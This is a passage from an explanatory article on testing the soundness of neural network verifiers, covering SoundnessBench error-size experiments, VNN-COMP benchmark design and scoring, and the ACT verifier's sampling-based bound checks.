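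Zhou and colleagues also measured how large an error has to be before the benchmark reveals it. They modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to shrink the input region and all hidden bounds toward the values for the unchanged input. On four convolutional networks, the first false certificate appeared only when the bounds had shrunk by 26 to 50 percent, so the benchmark would have missed a program that made all its bounds a fifth too narrow. In a second test, the verifiers skipped randomly chosen cases in branch and bound, and they had to skip at least 38 percent before a false certificate appeared.

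*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the competition included a version of the benchmark in which every instance has a counterexample. A tool that certifies any of these instances probably has a bug. But developers who know that every instance has a counterexample could make their tool avoid certifying them. The mixed version was designed to prevent this.

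### Checking bounds while the verifier runs

SoundnessBench tests a verifier's final answer on specially trained networks. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, tests its own bounds on whatever network it is analysing. According to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether the resulting values fall within the bounds it has computed. A value outside the bounds reveals an error, even if no one knows whether the network is robust.

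In the small network of Singh and colleagues, the neuron x7 ranges from 0 to 2. If a faulty program reported an upper bound of 1.9, running the network at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would expose the error, because x7 is 2 there. But x7 exceeds 1.9 for only about one in 39 random inputs from the square. With hundreds of input values instead of two, inputs that violate a wrong bound may be so rare that sampling never finds one. The check is therefore best at catching large errors, and passing it doesn't prove the bounds correct.

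In the competition's regular track, ACT had 10 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with 94 for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts don't separate false certificates from faulty counterexamples, so they can't show how well ACT's check works.

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the organizers accept a claimed violation only if the tool claiming it supplies a valid counterexample. A false certificate can therefore still earn points if no other tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers where they exist, and in the longer term they want verifiers to supply a proof with each certificate. A separate program could then check the proof without relying on the verifier's code. Some verifiers already produce such proofs, but Zhou and colleagues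 note that existing methods are built for particular verifiers and can't test most others.
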